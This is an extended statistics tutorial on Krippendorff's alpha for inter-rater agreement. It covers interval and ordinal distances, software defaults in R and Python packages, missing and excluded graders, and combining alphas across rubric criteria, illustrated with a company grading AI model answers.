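| Krippendorff's ordinal | 0.193 |
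| Gwet's ordinal | 0.606 |
| Interval | 0.707 |

The interval figure, 0.707, is high because squared differences make the one terrible answer account for most of the expected disagreement, and the graders agreed about that answer. Krippendorff's ordinal distances treat it only as the lowest-ranked answer, so the graders' near-random grades for the other twenty have more influence, and alpha falls to 0.193. The interval figure is more useful if the company wants to catch terrible answers, and the ordinal figure is more useful if it wants to choose between two models that both score between 4 and 5. Gwet dislikes the dependence of ordinal distances on grade frequencies, but here it helps the company avoid overestimating how reliably the graders can separate good answers.

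### Interval alpha as a share of variance

The average squared difference between two random draws from a distribution is twice its variance. With squared differences, D_o is therefore twice the average variance of the grades within an item, and D_e is twice the variance of all the grades together, so alpha is one minus the ratio of these variances. In the four-by-twelve data, the variances are 0.217 and 1.436, and alpha is 1 − 0.217/1.436 = 0.849.

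Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, connects this to a standard model in which each grade is the sum of three parts:

grade = overall mean + effect of the item + error

The item effects vary from item to item with variance σ²_item, and the errors vary from grade to grade with variance σ²_error. Interval alpha estimates

σ²_item/(σ²_item + σ²_error)

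which is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two grades on the same item. It is the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between items. On this reading, about 85% of the variation in the example's grades comes from the answers and 15% from everything else. Statisticians call the model one-way because it has no separate term for graders, so one person's habitual harshness ends up in the error along with careless slips.

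Alpha tends to underestimate agreement in small studies. Hughes simulated studies of 64 grades each, and alpha fell short of the true value by up to nearly 10% with 16 items and four graders, about 15% with eight of each, and about 30% with four items and 16 graders. This happens because alpha's expected disagreement includes pairs of grades for the same item, as discussed at the end of the previous section. Hughes recommends a long-established alternative, the *analytical estimator*. With squared differences and no missing grades, it gives the same value as Moss's alternative, which leaves those pairs out. For the four-by-twelve data, it gives 0.853.

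For unordered grades, one can define the population value of alpha as one minus a ratio, the chance that two graders differ on the same item divided by the chance that two grades on different items differ. Hughes therefore seems to go too far in arguing that nobody can say precisely what population quantity alpha estimates for such grades. But he is right that the interpretation of alpha as a share of variance does not carry over to them unchanged. For ordinal alpha, that interpretation holds only for the grades' average ranks, which depend on the sample.

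The variance reading also explains a warning in Hughes's earlier paper on his R package. An analyst worried about extreme grades might replace squared differences with absolute ones, but Hughes calls the result disastrous because alpha comes out much too low. If grades follow the model with normally distributed effects and errors, absolute differences give an alpha of 1 − √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation, so a true value of 0.75 becomes 0.5. This alpha is still a valid comparison of observed with expected disagreement, but standards set for squared differences don't apply to it.

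### When a 1-to-5 scale counts as interval

Star ratings are the usual example of grades that look like numbers but only give an order. The documentation of a Perl module for alpha on MetaCPAN lists them as ordinal, and strictly speaking, so is almost every 1-to-5 scale that people use to grade text.

How the company uses the grades matters more than whether they are strictly ordinal or interval. If it reports a model's average clarity, it already treats the steps between grades as equal, so interval alpha describes the reliability of the grades being averaged. Switching to ordinal alpha would not make the average more legitimate. If the company only ranks the answers, ordinal alpha is the better match. If it reports the share of answers graded 4 or 5, neither fits well. It should first convert the grades to "4 or 5" and "below 4" and compute alpha on those, because only disagreements across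 that cutoff, such as a 3 against a 4, affect the share.

The grading instructions also affect whether it is reasonable to treat the steps between grades as equal. Equal steps are plausible when each grade stands for a count, such as the number of sentences a reader had to read twice. They are hard to defend for the liver scale in one of Hughes's data sets, where two radiologists graded 47 scans of a birth defect. Grade 2 means that the liver fills less than half of one side of the chest, and grade 3 means that it fills more than half, while the difference between grades 4 and 5 is that in grade 5 the liver also crosses the midline.

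When it isn't obvious which version to use, the analyst can easily compute both. If they are close, as with the company's 0.798 and 0.772, the choice hardly matters. If they differ as much as in the 21-answer example, the analyst should look at the distribution of the grades before quoting either figure. The analyst should choose a distance function before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a reason to prefer the higher number afterwards.

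### Which version a program computes

Many programs have a setting called "ordinal", and it doesn't always mean the same thing. The four-by-twelve data tell the versions apart:

| Version | Alpha on the four-by-twelve data |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.743 |
| Ratio | 0.797 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal | 0.815 |
| Gwet's ordinal | 0.834 |
| Interval | 0.849 |

The R package irr follows Krippendorff. In Lemon's *kripp.alpha*, the example output for the package's function is 0.743, 0.815, 0.849 and 0.797 on these data. Another R package, DescTools, contains the same function, taken from irr without logical changes according to Lemon's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Coefficient*. The Python package Evalica gives the same four values to six decimals, including 0.815388 for ordinal grades.

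Gwet's R package irrCAC uses his own weights, so its ordinal setting should return about 0.834. The manual page for irrCAC's *krippen.alpha.raw* strongly advises listing all possible grades when graders left some unused. By default the function considers only the grades that occur, so if no grader gave a 3 and the weights are based on counting steps, 2 and 4 could count as adjacent. A Python version, introduced in irrCAC's *Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients*, follows the same framework.

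Hughes's package krippendorffsalpha needs the most care. Its manual, *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Hughes, 2022), states that the ordinal setting uses squared differences, as the interval setting does, and that this may be inappropriate. Since version 2.0 the package also computes the analytical estimator by default. Hughes reports 0.756 with it for the example's nominal grades, and users have to select the "customary" method to get the usual 0.743.

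Other Python tools let the user choose the distance function. NLTK, a language-processing library, accepts any function and supplies one for interval grades. Toloka's *crowdkit.metrics.data._classification.alpha_krippendorff* accepts any function with values between 0 and 1, and uses nominal distances by default. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how often graders used the grades between the two being compared, which a function that receives only those two grades can't compute. Users can get around this by replacing each pairable grade with its average rank among all pairable grades, then using squared differences between ranks, divided by the largest squared difference if the program needs values up to 1. The sample call on the project page for Castro's *krippendorff 0.8.1*, a popular Python package, doesn't specify the type of grade, so users should check which type it assumes.

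The default settings are the most likely source of error. The functions in irr and irrCAC also treat grades as nominal unless the user specifies otherwise, so a company that kept the default for its clarity scores would get an alpha of 0.197 and might dismiss a usable panel. Users can also transpose the table by mistake, since irr expects a row for each grader and irrCAC a row for each item. Running the four-by-twelve data first catches both mistakes. If the table is transposed, nominal alpha comes out at about −0.05 instead of 0.743.

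## Missing and excluded graders

The four-by-twelve matrix has seven gaps, and the company's own matrices have gaps too. The cause of a gap doesn't change how alpha is calculated, but it does affect how far the result should be trusted. Some gaps are planned, as when the company sends each answer to three of its forty graders. Others are accidental, as when a grader falls ill or a form fails to save. Sometimes the researcher creates gaps by discarding the grades of someone who seems careless.

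*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) distinguishes grades lost through unforeseen events from grades that nobody had the chance to give. It also warns against showing graders only some of the categories, because people without the full list will put items in categories they otherwise wouldn't choose. No formula can make their grades comparable with the others, even though they fill the matrix.

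### Gaps by design

Suppose the company has 400 answers and sends each one to three of forty graders, chosen at random. The matrix has 16,000 cells, of which 1,200 hold a grade, so it is 92.5% empty. The agreement table still has three grades in every row, and alpha is computed from it exactly as if three people had graded every answer.

In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025) call this a planned-missingness design. The gaps are harmless because the researcher chose them before anyone graded, so they carry no information about what the missing grades would have been. In one of their examples, six assistants each grade 20 of 60 videos, and every video gets two grades.

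Each assistant in that example shares videos with several others. If every video had its own two graders who graded nothing else, nobody could tell a harsh grader from a careless one. Alpha can be computed without this overlap because it counts both harshness and carelessness as disagreement, but finding out why alpha is low requires it.

A cheaper plan is to have one person grade each answer and collect extra grades for only some of them. Alpha then measures agreement only on the answers with several grades. The result applies to the rest only if the company picked the answers for extra grading at random, and not, for instance, because they came first.

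### How much each item counts

Alpha weights each item by its number of grades. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* compares this with other schemes. Here is what four of them do to the nominal four-by-twelve data, with expected disagreement held at 0.779:

| Weight of an item | Observed disagreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every item | 2/11 = 0.182 | 0.767 |
| Number of grades (alpha) | 8/40 = 0.200 | 0.743 |
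| Number of grades minus one | 6/29 = 0.207 | 0.735 |
| Number of pairs | 24/110 = 0.218 | 0.720 |

The figures differ because all the disagreement is on items with four grades, so any scheme that favours those items finds more of it.

If chance alone decided how many grades each item got, all four weighting schemes estimate the same quantity and differ only in variance. An item with two unordered grades can show only full agreement or none, which is a crude measurement, so it makes sense to give it less weight than an item with four. The paper compared the schemes by repeatedly drawing random subsets of grades from four published data sets, which covered eight kinds of label. Weighting each item by its number of grades minus one gave the lowest or second-lowest variance for six of the eight, but the choice of scheme made little difference overall.

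Equal weights are better when the company wants to know about agreement on a typical answer and the number of grades depends on the item, for instance because graders avoid difficult answers. Some current tools always use them. *TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) presents a platform on which people grade facts extracted from text, from 0 to 10. For three or more graders, the platform averages the squared differences within each item, then weights all items equally. On the four-by-twelve data, its formula gives 0.859, while interval alpha is 0.849. Equal weights alone would raise interval alpha to 0.863, but the formula also leaves out the small-sample correction, and this omission lowers the result slightly.

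### Gaps by accident

Losing grades at random does not change an item's agreement on average. Item 2 has the grades 2, 2, 2 and 3, and half of its pairs match. If one grade is lost at random, three times in four it is a 2, which leaves 2, 2 and 3, where a third of the pairs match. One time in four it is the 3, and all the remaining pairs match. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before. This holds as long as at least two grades remain; with fewer, the item has no pairs and drops out of the calculation.

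The argument applies to observed disagreement. Alpha also divides by expected disagreement, which is computed from the same grades. This introduces a small bias that shrinks as the study grows.

Zapf and colleagues measured how missing grades affect alpha and Fleiss' K, the extension of Scott's pi to many graders. They took three simulated studies of 100 items, with five or ten graders, and deleted 10, 25 or 50% of the grades at random. Alpha's average error stayed under 1% in every case. They computed Fleiss' K using only the items that still had all their grades, and with half the grades deleted, it was 24 to 26% too low.

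This result is mainly about discarding incomplete items. If each grade has an independent one-half chance of being missing, an item with five graders has a one in 32 chance of being complete, so about three of the 100 items remain. With ten graders the chance is one in 1,024, and most simulated studies would have no complete items. Alpha would also do badly on three items, as it did in Hughes's simulations with four.

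Zapf and colleagues also had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer biopsies on nine characteristics. K and alpha agreed to two decimals on the eight characteristics with no missing values. On the ninth, where 10% of the values were missing, K was 0.74 and alpha was 0.69. Nobody knows what the complete data would have given, but alpha at least used every biopsy that two or more pathologists had assessed.

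A more damaging mistake is to treat a blank as a grade. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019), in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, simulated two graders and 100 items and deleted up to 30% of each grader's grades at random. Cohen's kappa had almost no bias when they ignored items with a missing grade. When they counted "missing" as a category, they got an estimate of about 0.30 for a true kappa of 0.80. In the four-by-twelve data, counting the seven blanks as a sixth type of error lowers nominal alpha from 0.743 to 0.577. This can happen unnoticed if a spreadsheet stores blanks as 0 or 99. Anyone who writes a custom distance function for Hughes's R package also has to make it return zero when either grade is missing.

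In the same simulations, keeping items with a single grade in the chance calculation, as Gwet does for some coefficients, gave almost the same results as dropping them.

### When the gaps depend on the grades

All of this assumes that grades are *missing completely at random*, meaning that the gaps have nothing to do with the items, the graders or the grades. Zapf and colleagues tested only this situation. They expect the assumption to hold in many studies where each item goes to a random subset of graders, but it fails easily when graders can choose which items to grade.

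Item 6 is confusing, and its four graders all gave it different grades. Suppose A and C had found it too hard and skipped it. The remaining grades, 2 and 4, still disagree completely, but the item has half its former weight, so alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.797. If a third grader had also skipped it, the item would have dropped out and alpha would have risen to 0.857. The graders would be no more reliable in either case. Weighting items equally protects against the first distortion, because item 6 would count as much with two grades as with four, but not against the second, because the item is no longer included.

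Extra grades can also distort alpha. Many teams ask two people to grade each answer and call in a third only when the two differ. Suppose two graders split on 20 of 100 answers, pass or fail, with about as many passes as fails overall. Alpha is about 0.60. A third grade on each of the 20 must match one of the first two, so the share of disagreeing pairs on those answers falls from 100% to 67%. Alpha rises to about 0.64, or to about 0.73 if every answer counts equally rather than in proportion to its number of grades. The increase doesn't show that the graders are more reliable, because the extra grades went only to answers where agreement could not get worse. The solution is to compute alpha from the first two grades.

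De Raadt and colleagues tested a case where the chance that a grade is missing depends on the grade itself. They deleted only grades in the first category, as if graders sometimes forgot to record a pass. Ignoring the incomplete items gave an error in kappa of at most about 0.06. They call the bias small, and the error was usually much less than 0.06, but the largest error occurred where the true kappa was 0.40, so it was 15% of the true value.

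The hardest case to detect is when separate pools of graders work on separate batches. Suppose the company hires two agencies to grade clarity, and one agency trains its people to be a point harsher. Within each agency, half of the variance in grades comes from the answers and half from error, so interval alpha is 0.50. If each agency gets its own batch, alpha for all the grades together is 0.60, because the gap between the agencies looks like a difference between the answers. If the company mixes the graders at random across all the answers, the same gap appears as disagreement on individual answers, and alpha is 0.40. (This takes a variance of 0.5 for the answers and 0.5 for error. The one-point gap adds 0.25, which counts towards the answers in the first case and towards error in the second.)

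The company could not discover the gap from the separate batches, however large, so both agencies have to grade some of the same answers. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) used this approach with people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who made four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. The paper's cross-kappa compares only grades from different pools. To separate a real difference between the pools from noise, the paper divides cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two pools' own reliabilities. A result of 1 means that the pools agree as well as their internal consistency allows. For the two agencies, cross-kappa would be 0.33 before the division and 0.67 after it.

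A study with few missing grades can also calculate the range of alphas they could have produced. Nominal alpha for the complete four-by-twelve matrix would lie between 0.47 and 0.79, whatever the seven missing grades were. The range is wide because three of them are on item 12, which currently doesn't count toward alpha. It would be much narrower in a larger study with a few scattered gaps.

### Removing a grader

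Grader C was the only dissenter on items 2 and 8, which makes C an obvious candidate for exclusion. Removing C takes out ten grades. It also costs item 11, which only C and D had graded, so D's grade there no longer has a partner. That leaves 29 pairable grades. Item 6 is the only one with any disagreement, and its grades 1, 2 and 4 contribute three mismatches:

D_o = 3/29 = 0.103

The column totals are now 7, 10, 6, 4 and 2, and their squares sum to 205:

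D_e = (29² − 205)/(29 × 28) = 636/812 = 0.783

α = 1 − 0.103/0.783 = 0.868

Removing a grader raised alpha from 0.743 to 0.868, but some improvement was almost guaranteed. When every grader grades every item, each pair of graders appears in the same number of the panels that leave one grader out, so the average observed disagreement of those panels equals that of the full panel. Unless all those panels have the same disagreement, at least one removal must lower it. A researcher who looks for a grader to drop will therefore nearly always find one, even if the graders are equally good and differ only by luck.

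For this reason, the company should set the exclusion rule before anyone looks at agreement, and should base it on something other than agreement. For example, the rule could exclude graders who fail control answers whose correct grade is known, spend three seconds on answers that take a minute to read, or give every answer a 4. A rule such as "drop anyone who agrees with the others less than 70% of the time" is circular, because it selects for the result that alpha is supposed to test. The company can still use such a rule if it chooses the graders on one batch of answers and computes alpha on another. That alpha is a fair estimate for graders who pass the same screening, so future graders would have to pass it too.

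Whatever the exclusion rule, readers need alpha with and without the excluded grader, the reason for the exclusion, and the number of grades removed. Alpha should also describe the grades that the company uses. If C's grades remain in the averages that compare two models, 0.868 is the wrong figure for those averages because it leaves out C's grades.

### Finding out who disagrees with whom

Two simple diagnostics show where disagreement comes from. *Leave-one-out* alpha is the value without a given grader. Hughes's package reports the change in alpha for any grader or item. *Pairwise* alpha uses only two graders and the items they share. For the four-by-twelve data, the nominal values are:

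| Grader | Alpha without this grader | With A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.715 | – | 0.852 | 0.489 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.852 | – | 0.557 | 0.876 |
| C | 0.868 | 0.489 | 0.557 | – | 0.627 |
| D | 0.675 | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.627 | – |

Both diagnostics point to C, since alpha rises only when C is excluded and all three low pairwise values involve C. But both use very little data. For example, A and C share only eight items and differ on three. The pairwise values don't average to the overall alpha (their mean is 0.710) because each pair has its own set of items and its own expected disagreement.

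Leave-one-out values can miss a pattern that pairwise values show. Suppose graders A and B always agree with each other, as do C and D, but the two groups differ on four of ten pass/fail answers, with each group passing five. Alpha is 0.48 and stays there whichever grader is excluded. The pairwise values are 1 within each group and 0.24 between them, which suggests that the groups read the instructions differently rather than that one grader is bad.

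Neither diagnostic distinguishes harshness from carelessness. Grader D gave lower clarity scores than A on all four answers they shared. Removing D raises interval alpha for clarity from 0.772 to 0.875, but keeping D's grades and adding one point to each raises it to 0.897. D seems to rank the answers much as the others do, so discussing what a 4 means would be more useful than replacing D. Comparing average grades on shared answers reveals D's harshness, which alpha does not show.

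With forty graders and three grades per answer, pairwise alphas are useless because two graders share only about 1.5 answers on average. The company can instead compare each grader with everyone who graded the same answers. Each grader has 30 answers and two fellow graders on each, which makes 60 comparisons. If the typical rate of disagreement is 20% and all forty graders are equally reliable, chance alone should push the worst grader's rate to about 31%, or somewhat higher because the comparisons are not independent. A rate of 30% is therefore no cause for alarm, but a rate of 50% deserves a closer look.

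Even a clear outlier isn't necessarily wrong. Alpha treats graders as interchangeable, so a disagreement between A and C counts equally against both. With more graders, the diagnostics can identify who is in the minority, but C may be the only person who read answer 2 carefully enough to notice that its error was of type 3. In that case, removing C would raise alpha and make the grades worse. Wong and colleagues similarly point out that, for whole panels, a low coefficient can come from difficult items, unclear guidelines or an ambiguous task, so nobody can blame the graders' qualifications without first ruling those out. To find out whether C or the majority is right, someone has to check answers 2 and 8 against the instructions, preferably without knowing who gave which grade.

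## Grading on several criteria

The company's panel graded accuracy and clarity, but alpha measures agreement on one criterion at a time. Grading on several criteria therefore produces a list of alphas, and most people want one number. They can report the whole list anyway, or reduce it to its mean or lowest value. They can also *pool* the grades, which means treating the accuracy of answer 1 and the clarity of answer 1 as two items in one large matrix. Or they can combine each grader's grades for an answer into a total score and compute alpha on the totals.

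These options give quite different figures for the company's own data. The table uses interval distances and counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The total score is the average of accuracy and clarity, with clarity rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.571 |
| Clarity alone | 0.772 |
| Mean of the two | 0.672 |
| Lowest of the two | 0.571 |
| Pooled | 0.900 |
| Total score | 0.633 |

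Listing alpha for each criterion is the safest option because it shows which criteria are unreliable. Lombard and colleagues call a single reliability figure for a set of variables "a very poor practice" because it can hide unreliable ones. They ask researchers to report a figure for each variable. Of the 137 content analyses in their sample that reported any reliability, 59% gave no figure for individual variables. In their own study, alpha ranged from −0.006 to 1.00 across variables, a spread that a single figure would hide.

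The mean alpha across criteria is easy to read, but high agreement on one criterion can hide poor agreement on another. The lowest alpha can understate agreement, because it tends to fall as the rubric gets longer. If twenty criteria all have a true alpha of 0.7 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be around 0.51 on average, compared with around 0.64 for two criteria.

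### Why pooling inflates alpha

The pooled figure for the company, 0.900, is higher than the alpha for either criterion. A smaller example shows how this happens. Two graders grade four answers on fluency and sourcing:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, grader A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fluency, grader B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sourcing, grader A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
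| Sourcing, grader B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On fluency, the graders match on two answers and differ by one point on the other two, so D_o is 2/4 = 0.5. The eight grades are four 4s and four 5s. Of the 56 ordered ways to draw two of them, 32 give different grades, so D_e is 32/56 = 0.571:

α = 1 − 0.5/0.571 = 0.125

The sourcing grades follow the same pattern three points lower, and their alpha is also 0.125. Even this low value overstates the agreement. Each grader gave the higher grade to half of the answers, and the two matched on half of them, as expected by chance. Scott's pi is therefore 0, and the 0.125 comes entirely from alpha's small-sample correction, which is 1/8 here.

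Pooling turns the four answers into eight items with 16 grades, four each of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The graders still differ by one point on half of the items, so D_o stays at 0.5. But a random draw can now pair a fluency grade with a sourcing grade, and the squared distance between them can be as large as 16. Adding up all 240 ordered draws gives D_e = 1,280/240 = 5.333:

α = 1 − 0.5/5.333 = 0.906

The graders agree only that these answers are more fluent than they are well sourced, and pooling the criteria counts that agreement on every item. Someone who knew that the model writes well and cites badly could reach the same agreement without reading the answers. If both graders added three points to every sourcing grade, alpha for each criterion would stay at 0.125, but pooled alpha would drop from 0.906 to 0.063.

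The gap between criteria inflates D_e, just as it was inflated for the two agencies in the previous section, where a gap between separate batches looked like a difference between answers. Pooled alpha is somewhat useful if the company wants to show that its model is more fluent than well sourced, but it doesn't measure whether the graders can tell a fluent answer from a clumsy one.

### Adding up the disagreement first

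Expected disagreement should compare fluency grades only with other fluency grades. To get one figure for both criteria, the analyst can compute D_o and D_e for each criterion separately, add up each of them over the criteria, and divide last:

α = 1 − (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.571 + 0.571) = 0.125

Each grader's grades for an answer can be treated as a point with one coordinate per criterion. For answer 3, grader A's point is (4, 1) and grader B's is (5, 2), so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. The squared distance averages 1 over the four answers and 1.143 over random pairs of points, so alpha is again 1 − 1/1.143 = 0.125.

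AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* traces this idea to Cohen's kappa, which equals one minus a ratio of two average squared distances. The numerator compares two graders' grades for the same item, and the denominator compares one grader's grades with the other's across all items. Distances can be measured between points with any number of coordinates, so each grade can be a set of scores, one for each criterion. Janson and Olsson developed this into a coefficient for several judges, now known as iota, in *A measure of agreement for interval or nominal multivariate observations* (2001). Their sequel, *A measure of agreement … by different sets of judges* (2004), extended it to items with different judges and different numbers of judges. They also argue that ignoring the correlations between criteria keeps the coefficient simple and easy to interpret.

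Iota differs slightly from the added-up alpha because it defines chance agreement as kappa does. Linden (2023), in *IOTA*, a module for the statistics program Stata, notes that iota is exactly Cohen's kappa when there are one variable and two judges. For the fluency and sourcing grades, iota is 0 and the added-up alpha is 0.125. The difference is smaller in an example from Janson and Olsson, reproduced in Gamer's *iota coefficient for the interrater agreement of multivariate observations*, where three judges rate the weight and height of five people. Alpha is 0.794 for weight and 0.713 for height. The added-up alpha is 0.763 and iota is 0.755, but pooled alpha is 0.990, because the gap between weights (about 77) and heights (about 171) is much larger than the judges' disagreements. Gamer's function for R accepts no missing grades, whereas the added-up alpha needs only two grades per item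 on each criterion.

The added-up alpha is a weighted mean of the separate alphas, with each criterion weighted by its D_e. Criteria with long scales therefore get the most weight. In the company's data, D_e is 0.491 for accuracy and 3.405 for clarity, so clarity gets 87% of the weight and the added-up alpha is 0.746. Dividing each criterion's distances by its own D_e weights the criteria equally and gives the plain mean, 0.672. If some criteria matter more than others, the company should choose the weights itself rather than let the scale lengths determine them.

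### The procedure

The calculation needs a table with one row for each grade and four columns: item, grader, criterion and grade.

```
for each criterion c:
    rows = all rows for c that contain a grade
    drop items with fewer than two rows
    n = number of rows left
    d = distance function for c    # if ordinal, build it from these rows

    within = 0
    for each item u in rows:
        m = number of grades on u
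        pairs = sum of d(a, b) over all ordered pairs of grades on u
        within = within + pairs / (m - 1)

    D_o[c] = within / n
    D_e[c] = (sum of d(a, b) over all ordered pairs in rows) / (n * (n - 1))
    alpha[c] = 1 - D_o[c] / D_e[c]    # undefined if D_e[c] is 0
    print c, number of items, n, alpha[c]

combined = 1 - sum(w[c] * D_o[c]) / sum(w[c] * D_e[c])
```

The weights w are 1 for the added-up version and 1/D_e for the plain mean. For total scores, the user builds a second table with one total per grader and item and runs the same loop on it, treating the total as another criterion.

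Many programs accept only one matrix and have no place for a criterion column. A user who joins the answer and criterion labels, so that "answer 3, fluency" becomes an item, will pool the criteria by accident. The user can check for this mistake by running the procedure on the 16 grades from the example. It should give 0.125 for each criterion, not the pooled value of 0.906.

### Different scales, and criteria that don't always apply

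Each criterion keeps its own distance function, so one rubric can mix error types, pass or fail grades and 1-to-5 scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces a software framework for such rubrics and recommends an agreement measure for each type of criterion. It also shows why the coefficients are hard to compare across criteria. In one test, an LLM graded 100 chatbot conversations. Its grades matched the reference labels exactly 87% of the time for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but at most 58% of the time for naturalness, an ordered one. Yet chance-corrected agreement was higher for naturalness (0.719 against 0.642), partly because near misses on an ordered scale earn partial credit.

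Some criteria apply to only some items. Sourcing, for example, may be irrelevant when a customer asks for a joke. If graders leave such grades blank, the procedure above uses only the answers that at least two of them graded. That is reasonable when graders agree on which answers need sources, but they may disagree.

Krippendorff handles a similar problem in the coding of text by measuring agreement on whether a topic applies to a passage separately from agreement on the code within that topic. For sourcing, the company would compute one alpha on "applies" against "doesn't apply" for all answers, and another on the grades. Suppose two graders each mark 40 of 100 answers as needing sources, but only 20 answers are marked by both, and they give those 20 identical grades. Alpha for the grades is 1, but alpha for whether the criterion applies is 0.17, so reporting only the first would be misleading.

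Recording "doesn't apply" as the lowest grade causes a different error. Suppose a yes-or-no criterion clearly doesn't apply to half of the answers, and the graders toss coins on the rest. Alpha is about 0 on the answers where the criterion applies. If both graders enter "no" for the others, alpha for all the answers is about 0.33, because the graders automatically agree on half of them. The framework by Rao and Callison-Burch lets a judge decline to assess a criterion, and its user decides whether to skip that criterion or to score it as zero, as partly met or as failed. This choice changes the total score, so alpha for the totals should use the same rule as the totals the company reports.

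### A pooled alpha in practice

Xie, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, present a dashboard that assesses how well groups of students work together. To check its scores, they had education researchers read 10 group discussions and score each from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions. They excluded one of the four researchers after a calibration review, which left two or three scores per discussion on each dimension. These are the results for the human graders:

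| Dimension | Mean score | Standard deviation | Average gap between two graders | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 76.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.300 |
| Communication | 72.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.525 |
| Compatibility | 76.8 | 11.4 | 12.6 | −0.085 |
| Contribution | 69.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 0.567 |
| Constructive | 71.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 0.465 |
| Context | 56.5 | 17.2 | 20.0 | 0.112 |
| Conflict | 47.0 | 19.4 | 10.9 | 0.731 |

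Xie and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.637 and call the agreement moderate. Only one of the seven dimensions has an alpha that high, and the mean of the seven alphas is 0.374. The overall alpha is pooled across all 70 combinations of discussion and dimension, so it also reflects the graders' shared tendency to score conflict about 30 points lower than climate.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If the standard deviations describe all the individual scores, pooled D_o is about 189 and pooled D_e about 529, which gives an alpha of 0.64, close to the published one. Differences between the dimensions' averages account for about 215 of the 529. Without them, alpha would be about 0.40, the added-up figure.

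Xie and colleagues also included the dashboard's LLM-generated scores as if they came from another grader. Overall alpha barely changed, from 0.637 to 0.639, but alpha fell by 0.095 for contribution and rose by 0.133 for compatibility. Overall alpha was therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding the LLM's scores.

Even separate alphas for each criterion need careful interpretation. Two graders differed by 7.9 points on average for climate and 10.9 for conflict, yet alpha was much lower for climate. The groups all had a fairly good climate but varied a lot in how they handled conflict, so a disagreement of the same size lowers alpha more for climate. A low alpha can therefore occur because the items hardly differ on a criterion, as well as because graders don't understand it. With ten discussions, each of these alphas is also quite uncertain.

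### Why total scores look steadier

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, studied essay scoring with a much longer rubric. Two to five trained graders had scored each of 631 German-language student responses to eight tasks, four in economics and four in medicine. Most criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response reaches a clear conclusion. Coherence was scored from 0 to 3 and, in economics, the number of arguments from 0 to 4. The total score was the average of the criteria, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, excluding a yes-or-no filter for responses that made no serious attempt.

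The next table leaves out the filter and compares the interval alphas of the other criteria with that of the total score.

| Task | Lowest criterion | Highest criterion | Mean of criteria | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Pilot strike | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Startup | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Wind park | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Breathing | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
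| Eye | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Circulation | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Middle ear | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Single criteria range from −0.03 to 1.00, but the totals stay between 0.57 and 0.75 and beat the mean of the criteria in every task. (Some of the perfect alphas deserve suspicion. For two of the three in Circulation, and for the only one in Middle ear, other reliability statistics came out undefined, which suggests that every response got the same grade. D_e is then 0 and alpha is undefined too. Without those two criteria, the mean for Circulation drops from 0.61 to 0.56.)

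Baumartz and colleagues conclude that the graders disagree about individual criteria but agree more on a holistic assessment. However, the graders never gave a holistic grade. The total is calculated from their scores on the criteria, and adding scores can by itself make the result more consistent. The total can still be useful when the scores on single criteria are not.

The fluency and sourcing example shows how much alpha for the totals can change while alpha for each criterion stays the same. If graders A and B swap their sourcing grades, A's become 1, 2, 2, 1 and B's become 1, 2, 1, 2. Alpha for each criterion stays at 0.125, because alpha doesn't depend on who gave which grade. Before the swap, A's totals were 5, 7, 5, 7 and B's were 5, 7, 7, 5, for an alpha of 0.125. After the swap, both graders' totals are 5, 7, 6, 6, and alpha is 1. The graders still disagree about the fluency and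 sourcing of answers 3 and 4, but the two disagreements on each answer cancel out in its total.

The usual case lies between these extremes. Take k criteria with the same alpha and the same variance, and let each grade be the sum of an item effect and a grader's error, as in the variance model for interval alpha. Let r be the correlation between the item effects on two criteria, and q the correlation between one grader's errors on two criteria for the same item. The alpha of the total score is then

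α_total = αR/(αR + (1 − α)Q)

where R = 1 + (k − 1)r and Q = 1 + (k − 1)q.

Suppose answers are graded on six criteria, each with an alpha of 0.40. If answers that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others (r = 0.5) and errors are independent across criteria (q = 0), the total score has an alpha of 0.70, because the errors partly average out while the differences between answers add up. If the errors are as strongly correlated across criteria as the quality of the answers (q = 0.5), the total's alpha is 0.40, the same as for each criterion. If the errors are correlated (q = 0.5) but quality isn't (r = 0), the total's alpha drops to 0.16.

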